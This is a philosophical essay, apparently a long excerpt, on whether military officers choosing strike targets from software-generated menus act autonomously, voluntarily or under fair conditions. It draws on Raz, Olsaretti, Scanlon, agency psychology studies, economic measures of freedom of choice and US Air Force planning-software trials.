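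An officer could have both sovereignty and non-alienation and still lack the right connection between them. In *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), Enoch discusses nudges, which steer people's choices without closing off any option. A standard example is a canteen that puts fruit at eye level. The customers keep the last word, and they may end up eating what they think they should. Enoch objects that the nudge breaks the connection between the two, since having the last word isn't why the customers get what they value. He draws a parallel with virtue epistemology, a theory of knowledge on which it matters whether a belief is true because of the believer's ability or by luck. Wall quotes a similar thought from Enoch's *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), where a life is especially a person's own if her values shape it "precisely because it is shaped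 by her choices".

A commander who always takes the highest-ranked target may get one that suits his priorities, and he was free to take another. But the target suits him because of the ranking, not because of his own judgement. If he instead compares the targets carefully, and would have chosen a lower-ranked one for a good reason, then the result fits his values because of what he did. He can only compare targets he knows about, though, so careful deliberation can't make up for the ones that the software dropped.

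### Whether feeling in control shows that one had options

An experienced officer might find this too abstract and say that he can feel when a decision is his. In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. Some psychologists have measured how it varies with the number of actions available to a person.

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to press a button while watching a clock hand that circled every 2.5 seconds. In the main trials, a tone sounded a fifth of a second after each press, and participants reported where the hand had been at the press or at the tone. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Many psychologists treat this tendency, called intentional binding, as an indirect sign of the sense of agency. Researchers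 can measure it without asking people how much control they felt, which is useful because people may adjust their answers to make a better impression.

Participants had to press one particular button in some trials and could choose among three or seven in others. The average errors Barlas and Obhi report for the 23 people they analysed give a binding of about 12 milliseconds with one button, 30 with three and 67 with seven. Only the difference between seven buttons and one was statistically significant, on a one-tailed test, which allows only for a difference in the predicted direction. The result would have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold on a two-tailed test.

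All seven buttons produced the same tone, so participants had no reason to prefer one to another, as with Raz's identical houses. If binding reflects the sense of agency, that sense grew even though the extra buttons gave people nothing worth choosing between.

Barlas, Hockley and Obhi (2017), in *The effects of freedom of choice in action selection*, measured binding and also asked participants to rate how much control they felt, a question Barlas and Obhi had not asked in their earlier study. Participants either followed an instruction or chose among two, three or four actions, which produced pleasant or unpleasant tones. Both binding and the ratings of control increased with the number of options.

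Automation and orders also affect binding. Berberian and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, found that people judged the interval between an action and its effect to be longer as an aircraft's automation increased, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?*, participants who were free to decide whether to give someone an electric shock judged the interval at 372 milliseconds on average. When they acted under orders, their average estimates were 413 and 411 milliseconds in the two versions of the task. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* found that the effect of orders differed between junior cadets and civilian students, which suggests that two people with the same options may not feel equally in control.

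Magicians can influence a choice without making it feel less free, which they call forcing a card. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a magician flipped through a deck, let one card stay visible slightly longer than the others, and asked people to choose a card they had seen. Ninety-eight per cent chose that card, and only 9 per cent noticed the influence. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes an experiment, presented as a magic show, in which people felt just as free about forced choices as about real ones. In one technique, the magician times his handling of the deck so that the intended card reaches the person's fingers just as they take one. This works less than half the time, but the people it works on don't feel less free.

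In these tricks, the magician steers people without removing any options, so the tricks are mainly a problem for what Raz calls independence. More deliberation may give some protection against steering. If a magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks someone to push one forward, about half of people choose the third from their left, which is easy to reach. The trick works less well if he reminds them that they are making a decision.

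Other tricks are closer to the case of the mistaken deliberator. The spectator really does choose freely, but every choice leads to the same card. For example, the magician might ask him to point to one of two cards, then keep that card if it is the right one or discard it if it is not. The spectator believes he has settled which card remains, but thinking harder about where to point would not have changed the outcome.

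Salatino and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had cadets play drone operators and decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Only some trials were morally difficult. The cadets worked without AI support in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another, and with a conservative AI in a third. In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced their decisions. An indirect measure of their sense of agency was higher in these trials than in the others, but they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

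The cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them, but they could attack or hold their fire either way, so the weaker feeling isn't evidence that they had fewer options. It could still matter in practice, because an officer who feels less responsible may take less care. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026) write in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* that as autonomous systems become more capable of making decisions, their influence on people's moral judgement and responsibility grows deeper and more complex.

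The sense of agency is mostly a feeling of having caused something. An officer who orders a strike on the only target he was shown causes the explosion just as much as one who chose it from forty, and he may feel just as strongly that he caused it. He can't discover by introspection what else he could have struck, because that is a fact about his situation.

An army that tested new displays by asking officers how much control they felt could therefore choose the wrong one. If officers respond to the number of options as the people pressing buttons did, a list of seven similar launchers might make them feel more in control than a list of a launcher, a radar and a command vehicle, although the shorter list would give them more of a choice.

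## Whether a condition on whole lives applies to one decision made on duty

The Man in the Pit lacks autonomy because he will spend the rest of his life there. If somebody had pulled him out after six hours, he would have had nothing important to decide during that time, but few people would say that he had stopped being part author of his life. The commander also has six hours. If six hours in a pit leaves a person's autonomy more or less intact, it is hard to see why six hours with a short list of targets should damage it.

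The commander also differs from the man in the pit in what he is choosing and for whom. Put as an argument, the objection to applying the range condition to him is as follows:

1. Raz and Wall require an adequate range of options for an autonomous life, or a long stretch of one, and not for each decision in it.
2. They require it because autonomy is good for the person who has it.
3. A decision to strike is a single act that an officer performs in a role, and the life it affects most is someone else's.
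4. A condition applies only where the reasons for it apply.
5. So the range condition does not apply to a decision to strike.

### How much of the objection holds

The claim about lives is correct. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall accepts that a single choice can be autonomous, but says that philosophers interested in well-being usually have a whole life in mind, or much of one. He cites Mill's view that nobody achieves individuality in one decision, however momentous. Wall would also accept a worse set of options for a while if it made the person's life as a whole more autonomous. For example, a medical student might have no say over her timetable for two years but gain a career otherwise closed to her. Likewise, an officer could lead an unusually autonomous life and still have only one target to choose from on a particular day.

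Wall says he values autonomy for what it does for the person who has it. Hurka's argument doesn't depend on that benefit, because he treats determining what happens as an excellence, and Wall allows that an excellence might add nothing to a person's well-being. But the excellence would still belong to the commander, and it would be a strange reason to give a family living beside a launcher for the army's decision to lengthen the target list.

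The point about roles proves less than it seems to, because people evidently do ask whose decision something was even when the chooser was acting in a role and his own well-being was not the issue. Suppose a law fixes the sentence for some crime at ten years, and a judge hears the case, pronounces the sentence and signs the order. It is natural to say that the legislature, not the judge, decided on ten years, even though nobody defends judges' discretion by arguing that it makes judges' lives go better, and the defendant has the most at stake. Raz's reasons for wanting options don't explain why people ask whose decision it was.

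The remaining premise is that a condition applies only where the reasons for it do. This is sound, but a condition can have more than one justification. Anyone who wants to require that the commander's list of targets offer a sufficient range of options therefore needs a reason other than Raz's, and that reason must apply to a single act done on behalf of others.

### Autonomy in a single choice

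Medical ethics treats autonomy as a property of single choices. A doctor must respect a competent patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even when the treatment would clearly be best for the patient. Wall mentions this view but sets it aside. It might fit the commander's case better than Wall's own view, because it applies to one decision and doesn't depend on whether autonomy makes the chooser better off.

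Accounts of single autonomous choices, however, tend not to require a range of options. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treat a choice as autonomous if the person makes it intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. A patient whose illness has only one treatment can still accept or refuse it autonomously. By that standard, a commander whose screen shows only one launcher makes an autonomous choice if he understands the strike and orders it freely.

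Hurka's argument applies to single choices, so it could restore the requirement for options. But it doesn't restore the reason to respect the choice. A doctor must accept a patient's refusal because the body is the patient's. The commander has no comparable claim over the enemy brigade, and his superior can countermand the strike without wronging him. So the argument can explain what would make a strike the commander's own work, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to ensure that it is.

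In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) applies Raz's conditions to software in roughly this way. He considers programs that help people pick films, plan journeys or manage money. The user still chooses, but from a menu the software provides. This had alarmed critics such as the writer Evgeny Morozov, who compared it to invisible barbed wire that confines people to a space they didn't choose while they believe they can go anywhere.

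Danaher thinks the software may help with the range of options. There are more books and films than anyone can consider, and some psychologists have argued that too many options leave people unable to decide, though he acknowledges the evidence is mixed. An assistant that has learnt someone's tastes can cut the list to things that suit them. Danaher worries more about manipulation, because an assistant can keep adjusting what it shows in response to the user's behaviour.

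Danaher limits his argument to people's personal lives and explicitly excludes military and government uses. Several of his reasons would fail without that limit. An officer's tastes are a poor guide to what he should strike, so fitting a list of targets to them does not improve it. Danaher also says that nobody has to use an assistant, whereas an officer's orders may require him to use the system. He says that each person is the best judge of whether a choice has made him happy, but an officer's happiness with a strike is little evidence that it was a good one. Bauer and Dubljevic (2019), in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity*, dispute Danaher's comparison between relying on software and relying on the mind's own automatic processes, but they too focus on the individual user's autonomy.

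Danaher's point about excess still partly applies to the commander. Nobody could compare four thousand targets in six hours, so a filter that reduced them to forty might give him more real choice. It is much less clear that he needs help cutting forty to three.

### Voluntariness and being forced

A different approach is to consider whether the commander acted voluntarily instead of whether he acted autonomously. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti developed an account of voluntary choice while criticising Robert Nozick's rights-based account. Her *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) argues that defences of the unrestricted free market depend on a mistaken idea of voluntariness. She defines a choice as not voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative.

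Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two cases that Olsaretti uses to separate voluntariness from freedom. Daisy's city is surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the way, so her staying is not voluntary. Wendy's city has a fence she could never get through, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes the place and would stay anyway.

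The standard for an acceptable alternative is objective, and Olsaretti suggests well-being as that standard. If the standard were subjective, a guest who considered champagne the only acceptable drink could claim that he had not drunk it voluntarily.

G. A. Cohen had used a similar idea in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), where he asked whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. He held that a person is forced to do something if he has no reasonable or acceptable alternative. A worker who could beg or starve instead may still be forced to take a job. On this definition, whether he is forced depends on his situation and not on his reasons for working. So a baker who would starve without his job is forced to bake, even if he loves baking and would do it for nothing. On Olsaretti's account he bakes voluntarily, because he doesn't do it to avoid hunger.

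Suppose the commander sees one launcher on the list, and the brigade will probably shoot down the infantry's helicopters at dawn if he strikes nothing. One officer in this position orders the strike because he can't let that happen. Another has wanted to destroy this launcher for weeks and would have chosen it from any list. On Cohen's definition, both are forced to strike. Olsaretti would say that only the first acts non-voluntarily, because only he strikes for lack of an acceptable alternative. If the helicopters were not flying and either officer could easily have waited, there would be nothing wrong with a list of one target on either account.

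Since voluntariness depends on a person's reasons, it also depends on what she believes. Colburn illustrates this with two bank managers whom the same robber orders at gunpoint to open a safe. Hilda obeys because she thinks that he will shoot her, so she acts non-voluntarily, even though his gun is empty and she could safely have refused. Grace has heard that the gun was empty and assumes that it is empty again. She opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, so she acts voluntarily, even though the gun is now loaded and she had no acceptable alternative.

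The commander can easily be in Hilda's position. He may strike the launcher because he believes that nothing else will protect the helicopters, even though an analyst could have found him the radar covering their route. Colburn concludes that people who want others to act voluntarily must give them acceptable options and tell them about those options. This is probably the most useful part of the account for a designer of target menus. Olsaretti, in a reply also called *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts his point about beliefs but asks whether it is right to count only some kinds of belief.

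They disagree about what can make an alternative unacceptable. Colburn describes a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in because doing anything else would be unacceptable. If moral reasons could make an alternative unacceptable, the swimmer would not be acting voluntarily and, on Colburn's view, would deserve no praise. So Colburn counts only serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being the chooser takes as his own. The harm must be more than anyone could reasonably expect him to bear. An option doesn't become unacceptable merely because another is far better.

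This implies, awkwardly, that the commander's decision might be non-voluntary if he fears for infantry he has led for years, but would be voluntary if they were strangers and he acted out of duty, even though their danger and his options would be the same. Olsaretti doubts that the moral character of the options should be left out, and a decision made on duty seems to support her.

Olsaretti's account is also hard to apply here because it is part of a theory about when people should bear the consequences of their own choices, such as the injuries of a worker who took a dangerous job. Whether the commander acted voluntarily may affect what he can complain of, but the worst harm from a strike falls on other people. Raz's condition was hard to apply to role decisions for the same reason.

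### Scanlon and the conditions of a choice

Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, asks why a person's having chosen an outcome can make it legitimate. He works within contractualism, which holds that an act is right if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon (2013) summarizes his answer in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*. People have reasons to want what happens to depend on their choices, but these reasons hold only under suitable conditions, so the conditions matter when others later tell someone that he had his chance.

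In one of Scanlon's examples, the owners of a gym that is closing tell members that anything left in the lockers after 1 April will go to charity. A member means to collect his tennis racquet but forgets. He never decided to give it up, yet he can hardly complain, because the owners gave him the choice and fair notice of it. Scanlon concludes that having a choice matters more fundamentally than making one. He denies that voluntariness, as a matter of what the person had in mind, is generally necessary or sufficient for that person to be responsible for a result.

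Scanlon gives several reasons for wanting a choice. One is instrumental, since a person who orders his own dinner is more likely to get food he enjoys. A present also means more if the giver chose it, because it then represents her taste and feelings. Another reason is symbolic. In Scanlon's example, teenagers feel humiliated when their mothers choose their clothes, because this treats them as incompetent.

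The same reasons can count against having a choice. If the menu is in a language a diner can't read, he may do better to let someone else order. Scanlon also cites Sophie, who in William Styron's novel has to choose which of her two children will live. He thinks it would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because then no one could have taken the result to show that she loved one child more.

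For the commander, the instrumental reason concerns the mission's success and the safety of others. The representational reason may count against giving him the choice, since few officers would want a death to express their preferences. The symbolic reason fits his case better, because an officer whose army trained him to judge targets and now lets him only confirm them could reasonably feel that it no longer trusts his judgement.

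Suppose the strike sets off missiles stored beside the launcher and kills a family in a farmhouse. The army wants to hold the commander responsible because he could have withheld the order. On Scanlon's account, it has to ask whether this choice gave him as much protection against such an outcome as he could reasonably demand. The answer depends on how much time he had, whether the pictures showed the farmhouse, whether anyone warned him about the stored missiles, and what else he could have struck. If a radar stood in an empty field and the system left it off his list to save space on the screen, he has good grounds for complaint, but his grounds are much weaker if no sensor could have found the radar.

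The burden of providing better conditions therefore matters. Scanlon says there is a limit to the trouble the gym's owner must take before throwing out someone's old shoes. On his view, an army's good reasons for offering a short list help to settle whether the conditions were good enough, whereas on Wall's view those reasons would not make the list long enough.

Blame can be a separate matter. In his 1986 lectures, Scanlon also considers a "Quality of Will" theory, which draws on P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment responds to the attitude someone's action reveals. If the commander saw the farmhouse and didn't care about the family, a short list of targets doesn't excuse his indifference. Colburn doubts that Scanlon's later book distinguishes clearly between being open to blame and being responsible for the resulting burdens. The commander's case suggests that such a distinction is useful,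 since he might have been callous and also have had too little to choose from.

None of this justifies the deaths to the family, who had no choice. But under contractualism we can also ask what principles the family could reasonably reject. They could object to a principle that allowed armies to work from lists so short that they left out safer targets without anyone noticing, if longer lists would add little burden. This reason for a wider range of options goes beyond Scanlon's own examples, but it doesn't depend on the commander's well-being, so it answers the objection more directly than the other approaches do.

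This reason is limited, though. A second launcher beside the same farmhouse gives the commander another option but doesn't help the family. And if a machine reliably chose the safest target without any officer, the family might reasonably prefer the machine. They want a safer target to be on the list and to be chosen, whether by a person or a machine. Whether the choice is the commander's own matters to them only if officers who really choose are more careful.

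### Where the verdicts differ

The accounts disagree even about simple cases. In the table, all three commanders strike a launcher.

| What the commander faces | Did he determine much by choosing? (Hurka) | Was it voluntary? (Olsaretti) | Were the conditions good enough? (Scanlon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three near-identical launchers, plenty of time, and no harm in waiting | Very little | Yes | Probably, unless the army could easily have offered something safer |
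| One launcher, which he wrongly thinks is the only way to save the helicopters | Only whether to strike it | No, if danger to the crews counts | No, if his staff could easily have told him about the radar |
| A launcher, a radar and a command vehicle, but ten minutes to decide and no pictures | A good deal | Yes, if he prefers the launcher | Probably not |

Only Hurka's argument gives a reason to object to the launchers in the first row simply because they are so alike. The commander in the last row has varied options and isn't acting because he lacks an alternative, but he has had no chance to learn what he needs to know about any of his targets. An army that adopted Olsaretti's test could leave both menus as they are, while one that adopted Scanlon's would turn its attention to the missing pictures. In *Reply to Serena Olsaretti*, Scanlon (2013) answers her objections to his account of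 how choice helps to justify principles and institutions, so the two views are also rivals in the literature.

Hurka's argument is the closest to the idea of authorship, because it is about how much of the outcome the chooser settled, but he explains the least about why anyone else should care. Scanlon explains that better, though his account is further from the idea of authorship. An army that wanted both strengths would have to draw on both theories.

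### A career of approving menus

Raz's original condition might apply again if an officer chose from enough machine-made menus. An officer who chooses from ten menus a shift, 200 shifts a year, for three years will make 6,000 such decisions over a substantial part of his working life, so the man who spent one afternoon in the pit is no longer a fair comparison.

Even so, most officers in this position would probably meet the condition. Raz's test of capacities covers everything a person does, and an officer has friends, perhaps a family, and other duties. He may also be able to leave.

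The officer's choice to join doesn't settle the matter, however, because on Wall's view a person can autonomously choose a life and then not live it autonomously. Wall also quotes Raz's remark that the longer people are committed to a project, the less able they are to replace it. An officer who has spent twenty years learning to plan attacks, and then finds his job is to confirm a computer's plans, has lost something like what the family farmer loses. He keeps his rank and salary but can't continue the work he built his life around.

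The officer might also lose the skill itself. Danaher grants that people who hand a mental task to software will plausibly get worse at it, but he thinks the loss is often worth accepting. He gladly leaves his own budgeting to software, because he was bad at it and found it boring. He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the loss of skill would spread widely, and the practical benefits are slight. Military targeting software would rarely meet all three conditions, since its practical benefits can be large, but the officer could still be worse off for using it.

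This is a complaint about the officer's life, and the army could address it without changing any list of targets, such as by moving him to another post every year. His life might then satisfy the range condition even though each strike decision offered as few options as before. Conversely, an officer could make one well-informed choice from a wide range of targets on the last day of a career he had come to hate.

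A long posting, unlike six hours, gives him a chance to influence what later menus contain. After a few hundred menus, he may notice that generators never appear, ask why, and persuade someone to lower the threshold. But if the settings are fixed elsewhere and nobody answers his questions, he will have seen 6,000 menus in three years and have no more influence over their contents than he had on the first day.

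## How to measure the range of a target menu

An officer who suspects that his target menus have become narrower needs a way to compare them, and so does an army choosing between two systems. Economists took up a similar problem in the 1980s because their standard method ignores every option except the one a person picks. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By the standard method, she does equally well whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many attractive ones. Economists who thought this was wrong needed to measure what the other careers added, and the simplest way is to count them.

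### Three assumptions that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms, or basic assumptions, has to measure freedom of choice by counting. They compare finite sets of options. Write A ≿ B when set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B when it offers more, and A ∼ B when the two offer the same amount. The comparison must be transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The axioms are:

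1. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. So {x} ∼ {y} for any x and y.
2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. So {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. So if z is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, where "∪ {z}" means "with z added".

It follows that A ≿ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B, regardless of what the options are.

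A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose one commander can strike either of two launchers, L₁ and L₂, and another can strike a radar, R, or a fuel depot, F. The first axiom gives {L₁} ∼ {R}. By the third axiom, adding L₂ to both sets gives {L₁, L₂} ∼ {R, L₂}. The first axiom also gives {L₂} ∼ {F}, and adding R to both gives {R, L₂} ∼ {R, F}. By transitivity, {L₁, L₂} ∼ {R, F}, so the two launchers offer as much freedom as the radar and the depot. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and the second axiom ensures that a larger set ranks above a smaller one.

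Pattanaik and Xu call counting options a "naive principle" in their summary, and they did not recommend this result. The theorem is useful because it implies that anyone who dislikes counting must reject at least one of the axioms.

*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) gives an example that challenges the third axiom. Suppose one traveller can reach a city only by blue car and another only by train. Neither has a choice, so we might agree that they are equally free. If each is then also given a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, but the first traveller can choose only a colour, while the second can choose how to travel. Bervoets and Gravel find a similar thought in Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is more valuable than a stone but denied that two angels must therefore be more valuable than an angel and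 a stone.

The third axiom is wrong because it assumes that an option adds the same amount of range whatever else is on the menu. A launcher adds little to a menu that already has one, but a good deal to a menu that has only a radar. Raz makes this point with his example of identical houses. A long menu can easily consist of such near-copies.

Near-copies do have one use, as backups. If a launcher drives away before the missile arrives, a commander with twenty-nine others can strike the next one. So the number of options is a reasonable measure of how well a plan can survive bad luck. But a commander could have plenty of backups even if every target on his menu served the same purpose equally well.

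### Dreadful options and the best option

Amartya Sen objected to counting options for a different reason. He argued that three dreadful options do not give a person as much freedom as three good ones. In one of his examples, a man wants to walk home from his office. If others let him hop home on one leg but not walk, he has one option, just as he would if they let him walk but not hop. Under the first axiom, he is equally free in both cases, which Sen found absurd. The example also casts doubt on the second axiom, since letting the man hop as well as walk hardly makes him freer.

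The same could happen on a target menu. Suppose the software lists two radars because it hasn't detected that yesterday's strike destroyed one of them. The commander knows that radar is destroyed and has no use for hitting it again. The menu has two targets, but he gains nothing from the destroyed one being on it.

Even if a person's preferences matter, valuing a set only by its best option cannot measure range, because it gives no weight to having anything to choose between. Economists call this the indirect utility approach, and it is the standard method that made Jill's other careers worthless. In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed that a complete and transitive ranking of menus takes this form if adding everything on menu B to menu A makes no difference whenever A is at least as good as B. By this method, software that showed the commander only the best target would give him as much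 as software that showed him all forty. That may be true of the result of the strike, but not of his range of options. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* avoids the problem by treating quality as separate from number and variety.

Most people seem to care about options beyond the best one. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries. Participants compared 15 pairs of menus of hospitals, as though advising on two identical patients. For each pair, they said which menu gave more freedom of choice, which contained the best hospital, and which was better overall. In some cases, a participant thought one menu gave more freedom but the other's best hospital was at least as good. If they still preferred the freer menu overall, the researchers took this as a sign that they valued freedom for its own sake. More than 80 per cent of participants did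 this at least once, and participants as a whole preferred the freer menu in 48 per cent of such cases.

Ferreira and colleagues also tested which of 23 rules best matched each person's answers. When judging freedom, a large majority answered as if they were counting options. When judging which menu was better overall, most followed rules that took quality into account, though the rules varied a good deal from person to person. This suggests that counting is close to what many people mean by freedom of choice, even if it may be naive as a theory. The study is weaker evidence about near-copies, because patients rarely face thirty hospitals that are practically the same. The participants also had nothing at stake. In an earlier laboratory experiment, people choosing menus for themselves valued a menu less than its best option, perhaps because they feared making a mistake.

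An officer with six hours might share that fear. But someone who hears that new software gives commanders thirty times as many options will probably conclude that they have more freedom, and the survey gives some reason to expect that mistake.

### Counting only eligible options

The economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed a more discriminating test in 1982. Like Sen, they thought preferences mattered, but they considered the preferences reasonable people could have in the chooser's position, not only the chooser's own. They called an option significant within a set if at least one such person would prefer it to every other option in the set. By their test, adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding any other option does not change it. No reasonable officer would prefer the wreck to the working radar, so adding the wreck to his menu does not increase his freedom.

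These two rules conflict with the first axiom, which Jones and Sugden had also proposed, eight years before Pattanaik and Xu. Adding the radar to a menu that has only the wreck increases freedom, so {wreck, radar} ≻ {wreck}. Adding the wreck to a menu that has only the radar leaves freedom unchanged, so {wreck, radar} ∼ {radar}. It follows that the radar alone offers more freedom than the wreck alone, but the first axiom ranks all single-option menus as equal. Anyone who keeps both rules must therefore accept Sen's view that one single-option menu can offer more freedom than another.

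Sugden later rejected the rule that adding a significant option always increases freedom. If choice is valuable because it exercises judgement, as Mill thought, an added option can leave the chooser with less need for it. Suppose a commander has three targets and has to think hard about them, because good officers could disagree about which is best. Then a fourth target appears that is plainly better than the rest. He would be foolish to want it removed, since the strike will achieve more, but he now has almost nothing left to think about.

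A later measure by Pattanaik and Xu gives the same result. It counts the options in a menu that are best under at least one reasonable set of preferences, which is close to counting eligible options. The commander's three balanced targets score three. Adding the plainly better target increases the menu to four options but lowers the score to one.

This measure excludes dreadful options, but it counts near-copies separately. If reasonable officers see no difference between thirty launchers, an officer who wants to strike a launcher will rank all thirty as equally best. Each is then best according to a reasonable preference, so the measure counts all thirty.

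It also requires someone to decide which preferences are reasonable. For the commander, this depends largely on his orders. If he has to weaken the air defence and may decide how, he could reasonably prefer the radar, the fuel depot or the command post. If he has to blind the brigade before the helicopters fly, only the radar makes much sense. Foster makes the general point that one very good option may be enough when all the possible preferences are similar, but a set needs variety to serve preferences that differ widely. A change of orders can therefore make a menu narrower even if its targets stay the same.

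### Counting differences in kind

To measure the range of a menu that contains near-copies, we have to account for similarity. Pattanaik and Xu published a way to do this in 2000, which Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom of Opportunity*. Someone first decides, for every pair of options, whether the two are similar, then sorts the options into as few groups as possible, with every member of a group similar to every other. The measure is the number of groups. Thirty similar launchers form one group, while a radar, a fuel depot and a command post form three.

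The sorting is harder when one target resembles two others that do not resemble each other. For example, some air-defence vehicles carry both missiles and a radar, so they resemble both ordinary launchers and ordinary radars. A launcher, a radar and one of these mixed vehicles make two groups, whichever group the mixed vehicle joins. But if a display has one tab for launchers and another for radars, and lists the mixed vehicle under only one, an officer might look for it under the other.

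Bervoets and Gravel think it crude to treat every pair of options as either similar or not, because a radar then counts as no more similar to a launcher than a bridge is. They examine a rule that instead ranks all the pairs by how different they are, then compares sets by the most different pair in each. The rule relies on comparisons rather than exact figures, such as the judgement that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon.

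Bervoets and Gravel admit that the rule has an obvious fault. If walking and taking the train are the two most different ways to travel between two cities, then under the rule a traveller who can do only those two has as much variety as one who can also drive or cycle. As a partial remedy, they suggest breaking ties by comparing the second most different pair, then the third, and so on.

The same fault would appear with target menus, since nearly every menu lets the officer reject all the targets. Striking a launcher probably differs more from rejecting every target than from striking a radar. If so, the most different pair on each of these menus will be a strike and the rejection, and a menu of thirty launchers could score almost as well as one with three quite different targets. Anyone using this rule would have to leave the rejection out of the comparison.

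Another approach gives each option a position on a graph. Ryan describes a 1993 proposal by Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert that treats the range of a set as the space enclosed by its outermost points. For targets, one axis might show how much a strike would weaken the air defence and the other how soon it could happen. A new target adds to the range only if it lies outside the space enclosed by the others. A target in the middle, which does moderate damage fairly soon, therefore adds nothing, even though it might be the one most officers would choose. This makes the measure better at detecting extreme options than useful ones.

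Counting kinds is crude, but it is the easiest of these measures to apply to a screen of targets. It also requires whoever applies it to state which differences they think matter, a judgment that is less explicit in the other measures.

### Four menus compared

Suppose a commander could face any of four menus. Menu A offers thirty similar launchers. Menu B offers a radar, a fuel depot and a command post. Menu C offers only the radar. All three also let him reject every target. Menu D is the same as menu B, except that he can also ask for more intelligence or name another target himself. The last column of the table assumes that his orders are to blind the brigade's radars, and that rejecting, asking for intelligence and naming another radar would all still be reasonable.

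| Menu | Options | Kinds | Eligible kinds under the radar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thirty like launchers, or reject | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| B: radar, fuel depot, command post, or reject | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C: one radar, or reject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: menu B, plus "gather more intelligence" and "name another target" | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Menu A ranks far ahead if we count options, with nearly eight times as many as menu B. If we count kinds, it ties with menu C, because its thirty launchers are all one kind. Under the radar order, it ranks below menu C, because the commander can only reject all thirty launchers, while menu C contains something he could sensibly strike.

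The other three menus keep roughly the same order, so the dispute in this example is about where to rank menu A. Menu B contains everything on menu C, and menu D contains everything on menu B. A very cautious economist might therefore say that D offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but refuse to compare any of them with A. Foster finds that this method leaves too many sets unranked, whereas counting ranks every set but with "profound arbitrariness".

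Whether rejecting every target is a real option depends on what the commander would lose by doing so. Removing that option from all four menus would lower each score by one and leave their order unchanged.

The score for menu A depends on what "like" means. The software's labels may omit a difference that matters to the officer, as with the launchers in the field and beside the school. If ten of the thirty launchers stand near houses, he could count them as a separate kind and score the menu three instead of two. A designer who relied on the labels might also count differences that matter to nobody, such as the model of a truck.

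Menu D is hard to score because the single line "Name another target" could give the commander access to dozens of targets that the software dropped. A score of one for that line is much too low if he has an analyst and two hours to spare, but the line may add no options if he has neither. The score depends on his option set, which can't be worked out from the menu alone.

"Gather more intelligence" raises a different problem, because these measures generally assume that choosing one option means giving up the rest, as when someone chooses between two careers. Ryan lists this assumption among the points that anyone measuring freedom has to settle. The commander could send a drone to look at the fuel depot and still strike the radar an hour later. Asking for intelligence delays his choice and may improve it, but doesn't rule out the three targets in the way that they rule out one another.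 He still has good reason to want it on the menu. If he has only ten minutes left, though, waiting for the drone amounts to rejecting all three targets.

### Software that makes thousands of plans

The United States Air Force reported the number of options as a measure of success when it tested planning software in 2025. In DASH-2, the second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, six companies and one Air Force team each had two weeks to build tools for matching weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made its recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

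Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme behind the trials, gave reporters a more modest comparison. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports him saying that human staff drew up three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software drew up ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore some 400 times faster per plan, but it produced only just over three times as many plans. The two accounts presumably count different things.

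All these figures come from the Air Force. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected the data on how the operators performed, and Henley writes for the public affairs office of another Air Force wing. The Air Force hoped to use the kind of software it was testing, so it had an interest in the results, though that is no reason to think the numbers are false.

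Not all the plans would have worked. Henley says the software was about as accurate as the human staff, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 per cent to more than 90. Claude told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be right if the staff's own plans also failed fairly often.

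If seven in ten plans worked, whether they came from the software or the staff, then by Claude's figures the commander would have seven workable plans from the software and about two from the staff. The software would still give him more to choose from, but he would not know which seven worked, and a subtle error is easy to miss when the next plan appears in less than a second.

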